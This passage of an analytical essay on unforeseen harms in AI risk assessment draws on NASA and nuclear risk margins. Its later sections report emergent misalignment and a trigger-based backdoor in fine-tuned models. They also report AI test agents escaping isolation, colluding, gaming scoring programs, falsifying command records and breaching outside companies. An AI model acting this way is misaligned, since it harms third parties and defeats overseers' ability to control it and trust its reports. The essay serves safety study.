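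The pill might instead slow the breakdown of the painkiller, so that 95 percent remains after each hour. The pump calculates the amount in the body rather than measuring it. If the calculated amount is at the limit and the AI keeps requesting as much as possible, the pump will allow 10 mg an hour, and the true amount will pass 150 mg within a day. In this case the world model is false. The proof is valid here too, because it shows only what follows if 80 percent remains after each hour.

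### Where the unknown harm comes back

Critics can therefore argue that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem of unknown harms into the specification or the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification. If the specification mentions only the amount of painkiller, the model may leave out the pill's effect on breathing, but if it forbids harm to the patient, the model has to contain a complete list of drug interactions.

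Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that accurate predictions alone do not show that a system is safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that a measurable stand-in for harm may track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once a capable AI optimises for the stand-in. They also report that attackers have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

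Their main reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps, because a pharmacologist who reads "80 percent remains" can ask whether that holds for patients with kidney disease. But she cannot ask about an interaction that nobody knows about. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because the AI would need an accurate model only of what its plan depended on, and could be quite wrong about the side effects.

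A more practical reply is to make the model conservative. Designers can specify a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities to them, and require the proof to hold for all of them. For the pump, they might assume only that between 80 and 98 percent of the drug remains each hour. The proof would still hold if the patient took the pill that slows breakdown. But the pump could give no more than 1 mg an hour in the long run, which would leave an ordinary patient with about 5 mg in her body, perhaps too little to relieve her pain. The model would still omit the interaction that stops breathing, though at so low a dose the patient would happen to avoid it.

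Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for a model that may be wrong. If the chance of error is at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps should meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a controller that acts every minute, with ε at one in 100,000, the bound is 98.6 percent over a day but only 65 percent over thirty days, which is one reason to approve a system for short periods and then verify it again. However, the calculation needs a value for ε, and it is hard to see what data could be used to estimate it for interactions nobody has thought of. The bound also allows only for errors in the model, so it does not cover harms that the specification leaves out, such as harm to breathing.

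Limiting what a system can affect looks more promising. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips with a remote off switch. A pump whose reservoir holds 50 mg of painkiller cannot give a patient more than that unless somebody refills it, however slowly her body breaks down the drug. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitors that compare the world with the model's predictions and switch to a trusted backup system when the two disagree. Blood tests could reveal that the painkiller was building up. A sensor that stopped the pump when her breathing slowed could catch the other interaction even if nobody had listed the sleeping pill, but this protection would come from detecting the problem in time, not from the dosage proof.

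A proof can rule out unlisted causes of a harm that the specification describes, as long as the world model allows for them, but not a kind of harm that the specification omits. Such omissions are likely to matter less when a system's effects are narrower, but transformative AI has broad effects by definition.

### The research programme in 2026

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a large effort of this kind, Safeguarded AI, since 2024. ARIA originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". In late 2025 it cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research. ARIA (2025) said it would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because it now expected many of the AI capabilities the programme needed to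 arrive without its help.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's director, Nora Ammann, sets out a revised plan, dated May 2026, that moves the £18 million intended for that phase into tools that let AI agents write and check proofs. She also acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and the plan turns instead to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. That choice has a good precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists eight new projects, which share £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce such proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. The programme ends in late 2027.

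This is less ambitious than the original goal, although proofs that keep hackers out of widely used software would be valuable whatever happens with transformative AI. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over writing proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which is where the pump failed. She wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

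Other researchers want the world model to keep learning. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a formally checkable model as they act, and detect and correct departures from what their designers intended. Such an agent could learn from blood tests that the painkiller was leaving the body too slowly, but only after it had given the patient too much.

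## How much do risk analyses miss, and can the missing part be estimated?

It may be possible to estimate roughly how much danger unforeseen harms add. Engineers have calculated the risks of rockets and reactors for decades, and researchers can compare those figures with the accidents that followed. If the analyses usually missed a similar share of the danger, the designers of a new framework could allow for that share without being able to name the harms behind it.

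Most of these figures come from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Analysts list the ways a system could fail, break each one down into events for which they have data, such as a valve sticking, and combine the probabilities. If the scenarios are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Three scenarios with probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 percent give a total of 5.9 percent. If there is a fourth scenario that nobody has listed, the calculation treats its probability as zero. Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues (2024) warn in the *NASA Risk Management Handbook* that a total based only on identified scenarios is "systematically non-conservative", meaning that it tends to understate the risk.

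### Sixty years of rockets and reactors

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-funded study by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, is the fullest attempt to measure how much risk analyses miss. It draws on sixty years of data from space programmes, nuclear reactors, aircraft systems and research on human error. The missing part includes risks that nobody had thought of and risks that people knew about but rated too low. Together these ranged from about the same size as the calculated risk to about ten times as large. For complex systems with little or no operating experience, they were typically four times the calculated risk, which makes the total risk five times the calculated one.

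The Space Shuttle is the best-documented case. In 1982 a contractor used engineering judgment to estimate the chance of losing the crew on a single flight at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later, another firm relied more on data and estimated about 1 in 35. NASA's first in-house assessment, in 1995, covered only part of the vehicle and gave 1 in 131. An unpublished analysis in 1998 gave 1 in 234. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, full assessments put the figure between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90. Engineers later used the full model to estimate the risk at each past launch, given the shuttle's design at the time and what they had learned since. They estimated 1 in 12 for the first flight, in 1981.

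To find out how much risk a careful analyst would have missed, Benjamin and colleagues edited this model. They gave the causes of the two fatal accidents, debris strikes during ascent and failure of a solid rocket motor, the probabilities engineers assign them today. The edited model represents what people could have calculated if neither accident had happened. The actual risk was about five times the edited model's estimate just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger broke up, and about three times the estimate before the 87th.

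These ratios compare two versions of one model, because nobody carried out a detailed assessment before the Challenger accident. One version also depends on an author's estimates. Even the hindsight model contains only causes that were known by the end of the programme. If the shuttle had a fatal weakness that was never discovered, both versions omit it, and the true ratio was higher.

Both accidents came from known hazards. Engineers knew before Challenger that the rubber O-rings sealing the rocket joints could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. They underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had gone well and partly because they had not validated their models properly. Benjamin and colleagues think that testing and the use of mature technology had already exposed most of the unknown unknowns. So the shuttle record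 is good evidence that risk analyses underestimate risk, but we can learn little from it about how much danger comes from harms that nobody has imagined.

There have been many more failures of uncrewed rockets. For 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998, 28 percent of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7 percent of all launches. The Soviet Union developed the Molniya and Soyuz rockets under extreme time pressure, and their initial risk was about ten times what known causes would explain. The American Atlas's was about three times. The Delta had almost no unexplained risk because it was based on the Thor, an earlier rocket that failed in five of its ten launches in its first year. Engineers had learned from those failures and replaced the unreliable parts.

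Most of these rocket programmes never had a PRA, though, so the study inferred the "known" risk from how failure rates fell over time. Failure rates can also fall because technology improves, which the study allows for in other data. Initial risks for electrical power and aircraft systems were up to 12 times those of the mature system. The study attributes a factor of two to better technology, which leaves a factor of six for causes that people had missed or underrated. For Army helicopters, missiles and radar, the same adjustment reduces a factor of six to three.

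Nuclear power allows a more direct comparison, because the risk was calculated before the accidents happened. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first modern full-scale PRA, estimated that an American commercial reactor would suffer a core melt once in 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the calculated rate. The first two accidents came within about 4,000 reactor-years, so the early rate was about ten times the calculated one.

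The causes of the accidents fit the idea that the study missed part of the risk. Its analysts had not allowed for the poor control-room instruments that let a fault at Three Mile Island become a meltdown. At Chernobyl, operators took the kind of harmful actions that risk analyses then did not cover. Only Fukushima came from a known risk, and counting it alone gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's prediction.

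Three accidents are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. If the calculated rate had been correct, the expected number of accidents in that time would be 0.75, with about a 4 percent chance of three or more. A 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from just under 1 to nearly 12. The study also concerned American reactors, while Chernobyl was a Soviet design. The count also depends on definitions. Benjamin and colleagues treat Fukushima as one accident, although they count three separate core-melt events there. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, a page from an anti-nuclear campaign group, cites testimony that a broader definition of core damage gives a rate as high as 1 in 1,400, and adds that experience is too limited for reliable predictions.

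### Why the figures come out low

Missing scenarios explain part of the error, and the way analysts work explains another part. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, observe that analysts often build a model to show that a system is safe enough, and put less effort into further modelling once the answer looks good enough. An analyst who estimates the risk at 1 in 50 when the target is 1 in 100 keeps looking for errors and extra safeguards to count, while one who gets 1 in 200 may stop. This tends to make risk estimates too low, even when everyone involved is honest.

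They also compare a new system with road traffic. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads each year, so the risk can be estimated without a theory of driving. But if a team with no accident records and little experience of driving tried to estimate the risk by listing every possible crash, it might think of a drowsy driver approaching a red light and forget about drunk driving.

Benjamin and colleagues found several conditions in the wider literature that make the missing part larger. Some are features of the design, such as complicated connections between parts, new technology, and scaling up beyond what the builders understand. Others concern the organisation. Managers may put cost or schedule ahead of safety, or restrict the flow of information between ranks. Oversight may also be weak where several suppliers share the work. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because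 one organisation's software worked in metric units and another entered data in imperial ones. Benjamin and colleagues particularly emphasise pressure to meet overly optimistic schedules and budgets.

Frontier AI seems to meet most of these conditions. Developers build larger models without a theory that predicts what those models will be able to do, and they compete to release them. Their risk analyses are probably no more complete than those of rocket engineers, who at least understood the physics of what they were building.

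### What nuclear regulators do about incompleteness

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls doubt about what a risk model omits "completeness uncertainty". Its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, revised 2017) separates this from doubt about the numbers in the model and doubt about whether the model represents the plant correctly.

A plant's analysts may have deliberately left out earthquakes, accidents during shutdown, or the effects of ageing and poor management, which PRAs typically do not address. NRC guidance tells operators either to extend the model or to carry out a bounding analysis, which uses pessimistic assumptions to show that the missing item could not matter much. For example, an operator might assume that every strong earthquake melts the core. If strong earthquakes are so rare at the site that the total risk barely changes, the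 operator does not need a detailed earthquake model.

A bounding analysis works only for omissions that somebody has noticed. For unknown ones, the NRC relies on other methods, such as safety margins. EverySpec's *NUREG 1855* (2009), a copy of the first edition's abstract, also mentions monitoring, feedback and corrective action. The regulators therefore require the plant to be stronger than it needs to be to withstand the listed accidents, and they monitor its performance, but they do not ask anyone to complete the list or estimate what is missing from it.

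AI developers could use the distinction now. For example, a company may know that it has not studied how thousands of copies of its model might interact. It could name that omission and at least work out a pessimistic case. If it states only that its evaluation "may not capture all risks", nobody can tell which risks it chose to leave out.

### NASA's margin

NASA requires its contractors to keep reserves for cost, schedule and weight because all three tend to grow. The shuttle programme, for instance, cost 4.6 times its 1970 estimate, adjusted for inflation. But NASA's safety policies did not require a reserve between a calculated probability and the highest acceptable one. In 2014 NASA's safety advisory panel called for "a healthy margin" between the two for the Orion spacecraft and its rocket.

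Benjamin and colleagues propose estimating total risk by multiplying the calculated risk by K, the ratio of total risk to known risk when a system first operates. The missing part is then K − 1 times the calculated risk. In an example from Dezfuli and colleagues, analysts calculate a 1 percent chance of losing the crew and expect K to be 5. The total risk is then 5 percent, of which 4 percentage points come from causes the analysts missed or underestimated.

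A designer can also use this ratio to work back from an acceptable total risk to a limit on the calculated risk. If the agency will accept a total risk of at most 1 in 100, and K is 5, the calculated risk must be no higher than 1 in 500. The table below lists the main categories that Benjamin and colleagues suggest, with their ratios. The last column is calculated from those ratios and the assumed limit of 1 in 100.

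| Kind of system | Missing risk as a multiple of calculated risk | Highest calculated risk that meets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk levelling off | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost | about 1 | 1 in 200 |
| New technology or tightly linked parts, significant time pressure, but safety still ahead of cost | about 2 | 1 in 300 |
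| As above, but cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety and management tends to be hierarchical | about 4 | 1 in 500 |
| Extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, highly hierarchical management, technology well beyond what its builders know | up to 9 | 1 in 1,000 |

The factor of zero for experienced systems comes from the rocket data. Across the programmes studied, the risk of losing a vehicle or its crew halved about every 40 flights, because engineers removed each new cause of failure once they had found it. At this rate, about a tenth of the original risk remains after 125 flights. Youngblood and Dezfuli doubt that better planning alone could remove the danger of early flights, since they think somebody would already have done so if it were straightforward.

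Using a ratio assumes that measures against known risks also reduce unknown ones. After the Columbia accident, NASA began photographing each shuttle in orbit to look for damage from foam. The photographs could also reveal damage from micrometeoroids, so a response to one danger gave some protection against another. A narrower repair, such as replacing one valve, would not have this effect. Suppose the calculated risk is 1 percent, the missing risk is 4 percent, and the new valve halves the calculated part. Multiplying the new calculated risk by five gives a total of 2.5 percent, but the actual total is 4.5 percent. A company could also lower its estimated total by listing fewer hazards. Benjamin and colleagues guard against this by restricting their factors to full-scale assessments whose results agree with experience of similar systems.

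AI developers have no such assessments. They can measure how often a model refuses a dangerous request, but nobody has a tested method of adding up the probabilities of every way the model could contribute to a disaster, so there is no sound figure to multiply by five. It is also unclear what would count as a flight for AI. A popular chatbot completes 125 conversations almost at once, while a developer may never make 125 major releases. Rockets also became safer mostly because engineers investigated failures and changed the design, not simply because they flew more. The direction of the error still applies to AI, so a total built from listed harms is better treated as a minimum than as a best estimate.

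Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, reach the missing part by a different route. They start from a judgment about the total probability of failure, based on similar systems. Launch vehicles have rarely failed less often than about 1 in 200 flights, so an expert would doubt a claim that a new one fails less than once in 500. If known and unknown causes are independent, the probability from unknown causes is

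P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K),

where P_T is the total and P_K comes from the analysis of known causes. With a total of 30 percent and 10 percent from known causes, unknown causes contribute about 22 percent. Treating both inputs as uncertain, as the authors do, gives an average of 23 percent.

One advantage of this method is that successful flights count as evidence that the system has no hidden, very likely cause of failure, whereas they barely affect a standard PRA. But the formula is little more than subtraction, so its result depends heavily on P_T. Rocket engineers can estimate P_T from decades of launches. For transformative AI, people disagree about this total, and no set of similar systems has provided an agreed estimate.

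### How much can a clean record show?

Operating experience can also give an estimate without a list of causes. Suppose that each run of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5 percent. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

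A developer that tests an AI system 3,000 times without a failure can therefore put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.1 percent. If people then use the system ten million times, a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 10,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the developer cannot tell from these tests. Lowering the bound to one failure in ten million uses would take about 30 million tests without a failure.

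NASA's experience before the Challenger accident shows how people can misread a clean safety record. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the exact formula, the 95 percent upper bound on the risk of losing a crew was about 12 percent per flight, or nearly 1 in 8, so the record was consistent with the 1 in 12 risk that engineers later calculated for the first flight. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 12, there would have been about a one in eight chance of 24 safe flights in a row. Yet by one account that Benjamin and colleagues cite, the successes made NASA confident enough to fine-tune the design until it broke. By the same arithmetic, very small risks are almost impossible to demonstrate. Showing with 95 percent confidence that core melts occur no more than once in 20,000 reactor-years would take about 60,000 reactor-years without one, four times the world's total experience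 up to 2012.

The rule of three concerns failures of any kind. In their wartime work on codes, Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds of event that have occurred exactly once, divided by the total number of events. If 40 of 1,000 incidents are of kinds seen only once, the chance is about 4 percent.

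Past incidents can be used to estimate how likely the next one is to be of a kind nobody has seen. Of the 1,000 incidents in the file, 960 have at least one other of their kind in the file, and 40 are the only one of their kind. Each of those 40 would have surprised someone who had seen only the other 999, so surprises make up 4 percent of the file. The next incident should therefore have about a 4 percent chance of surprising someone who has seen all 1,000.

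The Good–Turing estimate helps show how far a list of past problems can be trusted. If 400 of 1,000 recorded incidents were each the only one of their kind, a safety team that prepared only for past kinds would be unprepared for about two in five of the next incidents. However, the estimate depends on how finely the team sorts the incidents. It is 100 percent if every incident counts as its own kind and zero if they all count as one, so each kind should be narrow enough for a single response to deal with it.

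Both methods assume that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones, and a new AI model can break that assumption. Its developers may have given it new abilities or connected it to new tools, and users will find new things to do with it. Three thousand clean tests of the old model are then weak evidence about the new one. If the new model is a close copy, some of the old model's record may still apply, much as the Delta rocket benefited from the Thor's failures, but somebody has to judge how close the copy is. Even when the model stays the same, testers may write prompts quite unlike those of ordinary users, and an attacker will search for cases the testers missed. More tests of the wrong kind do not help, as in Young's example of the hidden coin.

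Neither method measures severity. If the next incident has a 4 percent chance of being a new kind, that new kind could be anything from a misspelt invoice to a pandemic. Suppose that 1,000 past incidents cost a million dollars each, and the next new kind costs ten billion. That incident does ten times as much damage as all the others combined, but the Good–Turing estimate gives it the same weight as any other new kind. Files of past AI incidents also contain only what people noticed and reported. These tools are therefore most useful for frequent, limited failures, and give little help with irreversible harms.

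### Should anyone put a number on unknown AI risk?

If neither margins nor records provide a figure for unknown AI risk, experts can still estimate it using their judgment. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability that AI will destroy humanity are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can get a probability from the record of similar events, as an insurer does, or from a well-tested theory, as an astronomer does for an asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI catastrophe has neither a suitable class of past events nor an accepted theory, so forecasters can rely only on personal judgment. Forecasters also disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median "superforecaster", a forecaster with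 an excellent record on ordinary questions, put it at 0.38 percent.

A good record on ordinary questions may not help with rare disasters, because skill at forecasting them is very hard to measure. Suppose two forecasters each answer 100 questions about unlikely events, one always saying 1 percent and the other always saying 0.01 percent. If none of the events happens, both get almost perfect scores, though their answers differ by a factor of 100. Even if 1 percent is the right answer every time, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the events will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that governments should be able to justify restrictions to the people affected, who cannot check a number that rests on private judgment.

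The opposing argument is that leaving out an estimate of unknown risks is itself an assumption about them. NASA engineers make this argument about spacecraft. Benjamin and colleagues say that omitting the margin for unknown risks is "tantamount to assuming" that those risks are small compared with the known ones, and Everett and Dezfuli say that a standard probabilistic risk assessment implicitly assumes that its list of causes is complete. Similarly, if a government report on AI gives a probability for each of ten listed harms and mentions unknown ones only in a sentence at the end, a minister who adds up the figures will get a total that leaves out the unknown harms. On this view, a rough guess would distort her decision less than effectively counting those harms as zero.

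This is a good reply to anyone who treats the sum of the listed harms as the total. It is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to relying on such totals at all. A person can decline to name a probability without believing that it is zero, and can still take precautions, such as buying a smoke alarm. Everett and Dezfuli go too far when they suggest that someone with no belief about the total failure probability has no grounds for even suspecting unknown causes. New technologies have produced many surprises, and these are grounds for suspicion whether or not they support a numerical estimate.

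The NASA estimate also rests on evidence that most AI forecasters lack. Its factor of five is rough, but a critic can look up the launches and reactor accidents behind it and propose a different one. Nobody can check the 3 percent estimate for human extinction from AI that way. An estimate may also do some harm if analysts stop looking for more hazards once it falls below the target. Still, people who refuse to give numbers should have to say what they will do about the unlisted harms, because anyone who sets a budget or decides on a release treats those harms as large or small, even without writing down a probability.

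Changing the question removes some of the disagreement. For deliberate attacks, Dezfuli and colleagues advise analysts to assume that a credible attack happens and estimate how likely it is to succeed, rather than estimate how likely the attack is, which changes with politics and the attacker's plans. A developer could likewise assume that a model is trying to get round its safeguards and measure how often it succeeds. Testers can repeat that measurement, and a sceptic about extinction forecasts could accept it, but testers must first think of something for the model to try.

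## How well have harms from AI been foreseen so far?

AI lacks the sixty years of records that engineers have for rockets and reactors, so nobody can calculate what share of its dangers people have missed. But several of its surprises are well documented, and for each of these we can ask whether anyone had described that type of harm beforehand and, if so, what the people responsible had done about it.

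Some surprises are unknown unknowns, which are harms of a type nobody had described. A misjudged harm is of a type people had described, but it arrived earlier than they expected or in a setting they had not considered. A neglected harm is one people had described and expected, but those responsible had not prepared for it. The Challenger accident was closest to a neglected harm, since engineers already knew the O-rings had a weakness.

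Only unknown unknowns support the sceptic's premise that some serious harms cannot be identified in advance. Misjudged harms are evidence of poor forecasting, and neglected harms of organisations failing to act on what people know.

The sorting has to be based on what people wrote or did before the event, because afterwards many will believe they saw it coming. A description should count only if it was detailed enough for a developer to act on. Somebody who wrote in 2015 that AI would one day behave badly did not foresee any particular incident. A single event can also involve more than one kind of surprise.

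### Emergent misalignment

The best candidate for an unknown unknown is a laboratory result that Jan Betley and colleagues at the research nonprofit Truthful AI published in February 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they found it by accident while studying how much language models can report about themselves. They fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for code with an answer that contained a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

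The tuned model wrote insecure code, as the researchers had intended. But when they asked it to rate how well it was aligned with human values, it gave itself 40 out of 100. Some of its answers to ordinary questions called for AI to enslave humanity, and one recommended muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who was fed up with their husband. The tuned models gave clearly malicious answers 20 percent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

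There is unusually good evidence that people had not expected this. Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the paper, reports that these researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans. Their task was easier than a safety team's, because they only had to recognise a listed result as likely, while a safety team has to think of the result itself.

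After publication, several people wrote online that the result was obvious. One commentator, Colin Fraser, had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably, but he was still surprised. Others recalled the "Waluigi effect", an older idea that training a chatbot to play a good character makes the opposite character easier to bring out. These expectations were roughly right, but too vague for a company to conclude from them that it should check a coding model's advice on marriage.

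Nobody seems to have listed the cause of emergent misalignment beforehand. But a chatbot that gives malicious advice is a familiar kind of harm, and developers already had ways of testing for it. A safeguard that checks a model's answers could therefore catch emergent misalignment without anyone knowing how it began.

Later work made the effect look both more common and easier to handle. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the effect in models trained on bad advice in eight fields, including law, health and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. But training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. When the training data was written by people rather than by a model, broad misalignment appeared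 only if the tuned model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The team also found the same pattern of internal activity in every misaligned model they examined, and it sometimes revealed the problem before their test questions did.

The rates vary widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) collected eight answers to each of 168 questions and found that 27 percent were misaligned after training on medical data, 35 percent after financial data and 27 percent after sports data. A few months earlier, *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reported rates of about 5 to 6 percent after training on aesthetic or scatological preferences, with nothing malicious in the data. That is close to the 5.9 percent that Betley's team found with insecure code, although the two studies used different questions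 and scoring. Perhaps a much wider range of training can turn a model malicious than anyone had thought, or perhaps these tests partly measure the disturbance that any unusual training causes. More than a year after the Betley result, researchers were still working out what they had found.

In a more worrying experiment, Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular trigger. The model then gave malicious answers only when the trigger was present. A tester who did not know the trigger would have seen an ordinary model however many questions she asked, because her questions would all have lacked the trigger, like readings taken only from room 0 in Young's example of the hidden coin.

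### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The agents ran with reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

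OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents separate from one another, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents were working on hacking exercises that a program scored. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on all the exercises. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scoring program, so that they could get it to accept the cheating.

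People had described most of this in advance. Designers had known for years that AI systems pursue the score rather than the purpose behind it, as OpenAI's boat-racing system did. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model which had learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight, so the company had this finding from its own researchers. The isolation controls are further evidence, because people build a barrier between an agent and the internet only if they have thought that the agent might reach it.

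The scale of the collusion, however, was a misjudged harm. Researchers had written about collusion between AI agents, but even Cotra, a specialist, did not expect it in this form or so soon. She lists five things she had wrong when she joined the investigation, including her assumptions that a few agents had broken out separately and that they wanted to steal the answers. She had not expected agents to give up their own tasks to get information for the others, or to work on falsifying the records of what they had done. In about 7 percent of the transcripts her team examined, the record showed one command while the agent had run another. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case was a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file.

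For OpenAI, the incident was also a neglected harm. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI was also slow to connect its agents with the attack. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) notes that the company learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found they had already been cancelled.

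The evidence about the earlier weeks comes from OpenAI itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked the outside investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. OpenAI's account of the earlier weeks is probably true, because a company has little reason to invent warnings that it ignored, but nobody outside the company can judge whether there were more warnings.

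### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led its competitor Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found six in which a model had gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each involving a different model and a different organisation.

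In the most serious incident, which involved four runs, the model obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that ran the test environment had noticed them, nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact.

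The cause was an ordinary misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner, which left the models connected to the internet even though Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter through a similar mistake.

bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) linked both companies' incidents to long-standing warnings. A newspaper can always find such a link afterwards, but the instructions to the models are better evidence of foresight, because Anthropic wrote them before anything went wrong. It knew that a model practising attacks should not be online and believed that it had arranged this. It did not check. Anthropic itself lists the precautions that could have helped: testing every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the runs as they happened, and reading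 more of the transcripts and network logs. None of these would have required anyone to imagine a new kind of harm, so this is the clearest neglected harm of the three cases.

However, checking a few transcripts might not have been enough. The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so a reviewer who read 10,000 transcripts at random would have had a 64 percent chance of missing all six. But Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting its full review, which suggests that they had gone unnoticed mainly because nobody had looked.

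The models' behaviour is harder to classify. The oldest one continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Another considered that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newest stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic finds this pattern mildly encouraging but warns against concluding much from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. The account also rests on the company's own reading of the transcripts until outsiders have examined them.

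### How complete are the lists?

Individual cases show which harms somebody had described, but not how many a typical safety team would have had on its list. The fullest evidence on that comes from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database kept by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. By the March 2026 version, the researchers had extracted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 categories, such as loss of privacy, cyberattacks and weapons, and environmental harm.

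The average framework covered 8 of the 24 categories. Coverage ranged from one category to 20, so every framework missed some that others had already published. Only 7 percent of the frameworks, about five, mentioned risks from several AI agents interacting, a category that includes collusion. A company relying on a typical framework would therefore have had no entry for what happened at OpenAI, even though the idea had already been published.

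The repository also classifies risks by when they occur. About 62 percent occur after a system's release and only 13 percent before it, while the rest span both periods or have no specified time. The breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models all happened during testing, which most people had thought of as preventing harm rather than causing it.

These figures do not show how many harms are missing from all 74 frameworks. Slattery and colleagues began with a six-part classification from 2022, then added or changed categories until every relevant risk fit. Risks that did not fit the original scheme included security weaknesses in AI systems and competition between developers. The final 24 categories cover everything in the database because they were designed to. For the same reason, the Good–Turing estimate cannot help. It depends on categories that occur only once, and even a category as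 rare as AI welfare appears in two frameworks. The repository is therefore good evidence that teams overlook harms that others have described, but it provides almost no evidence about harms that nobody has described.

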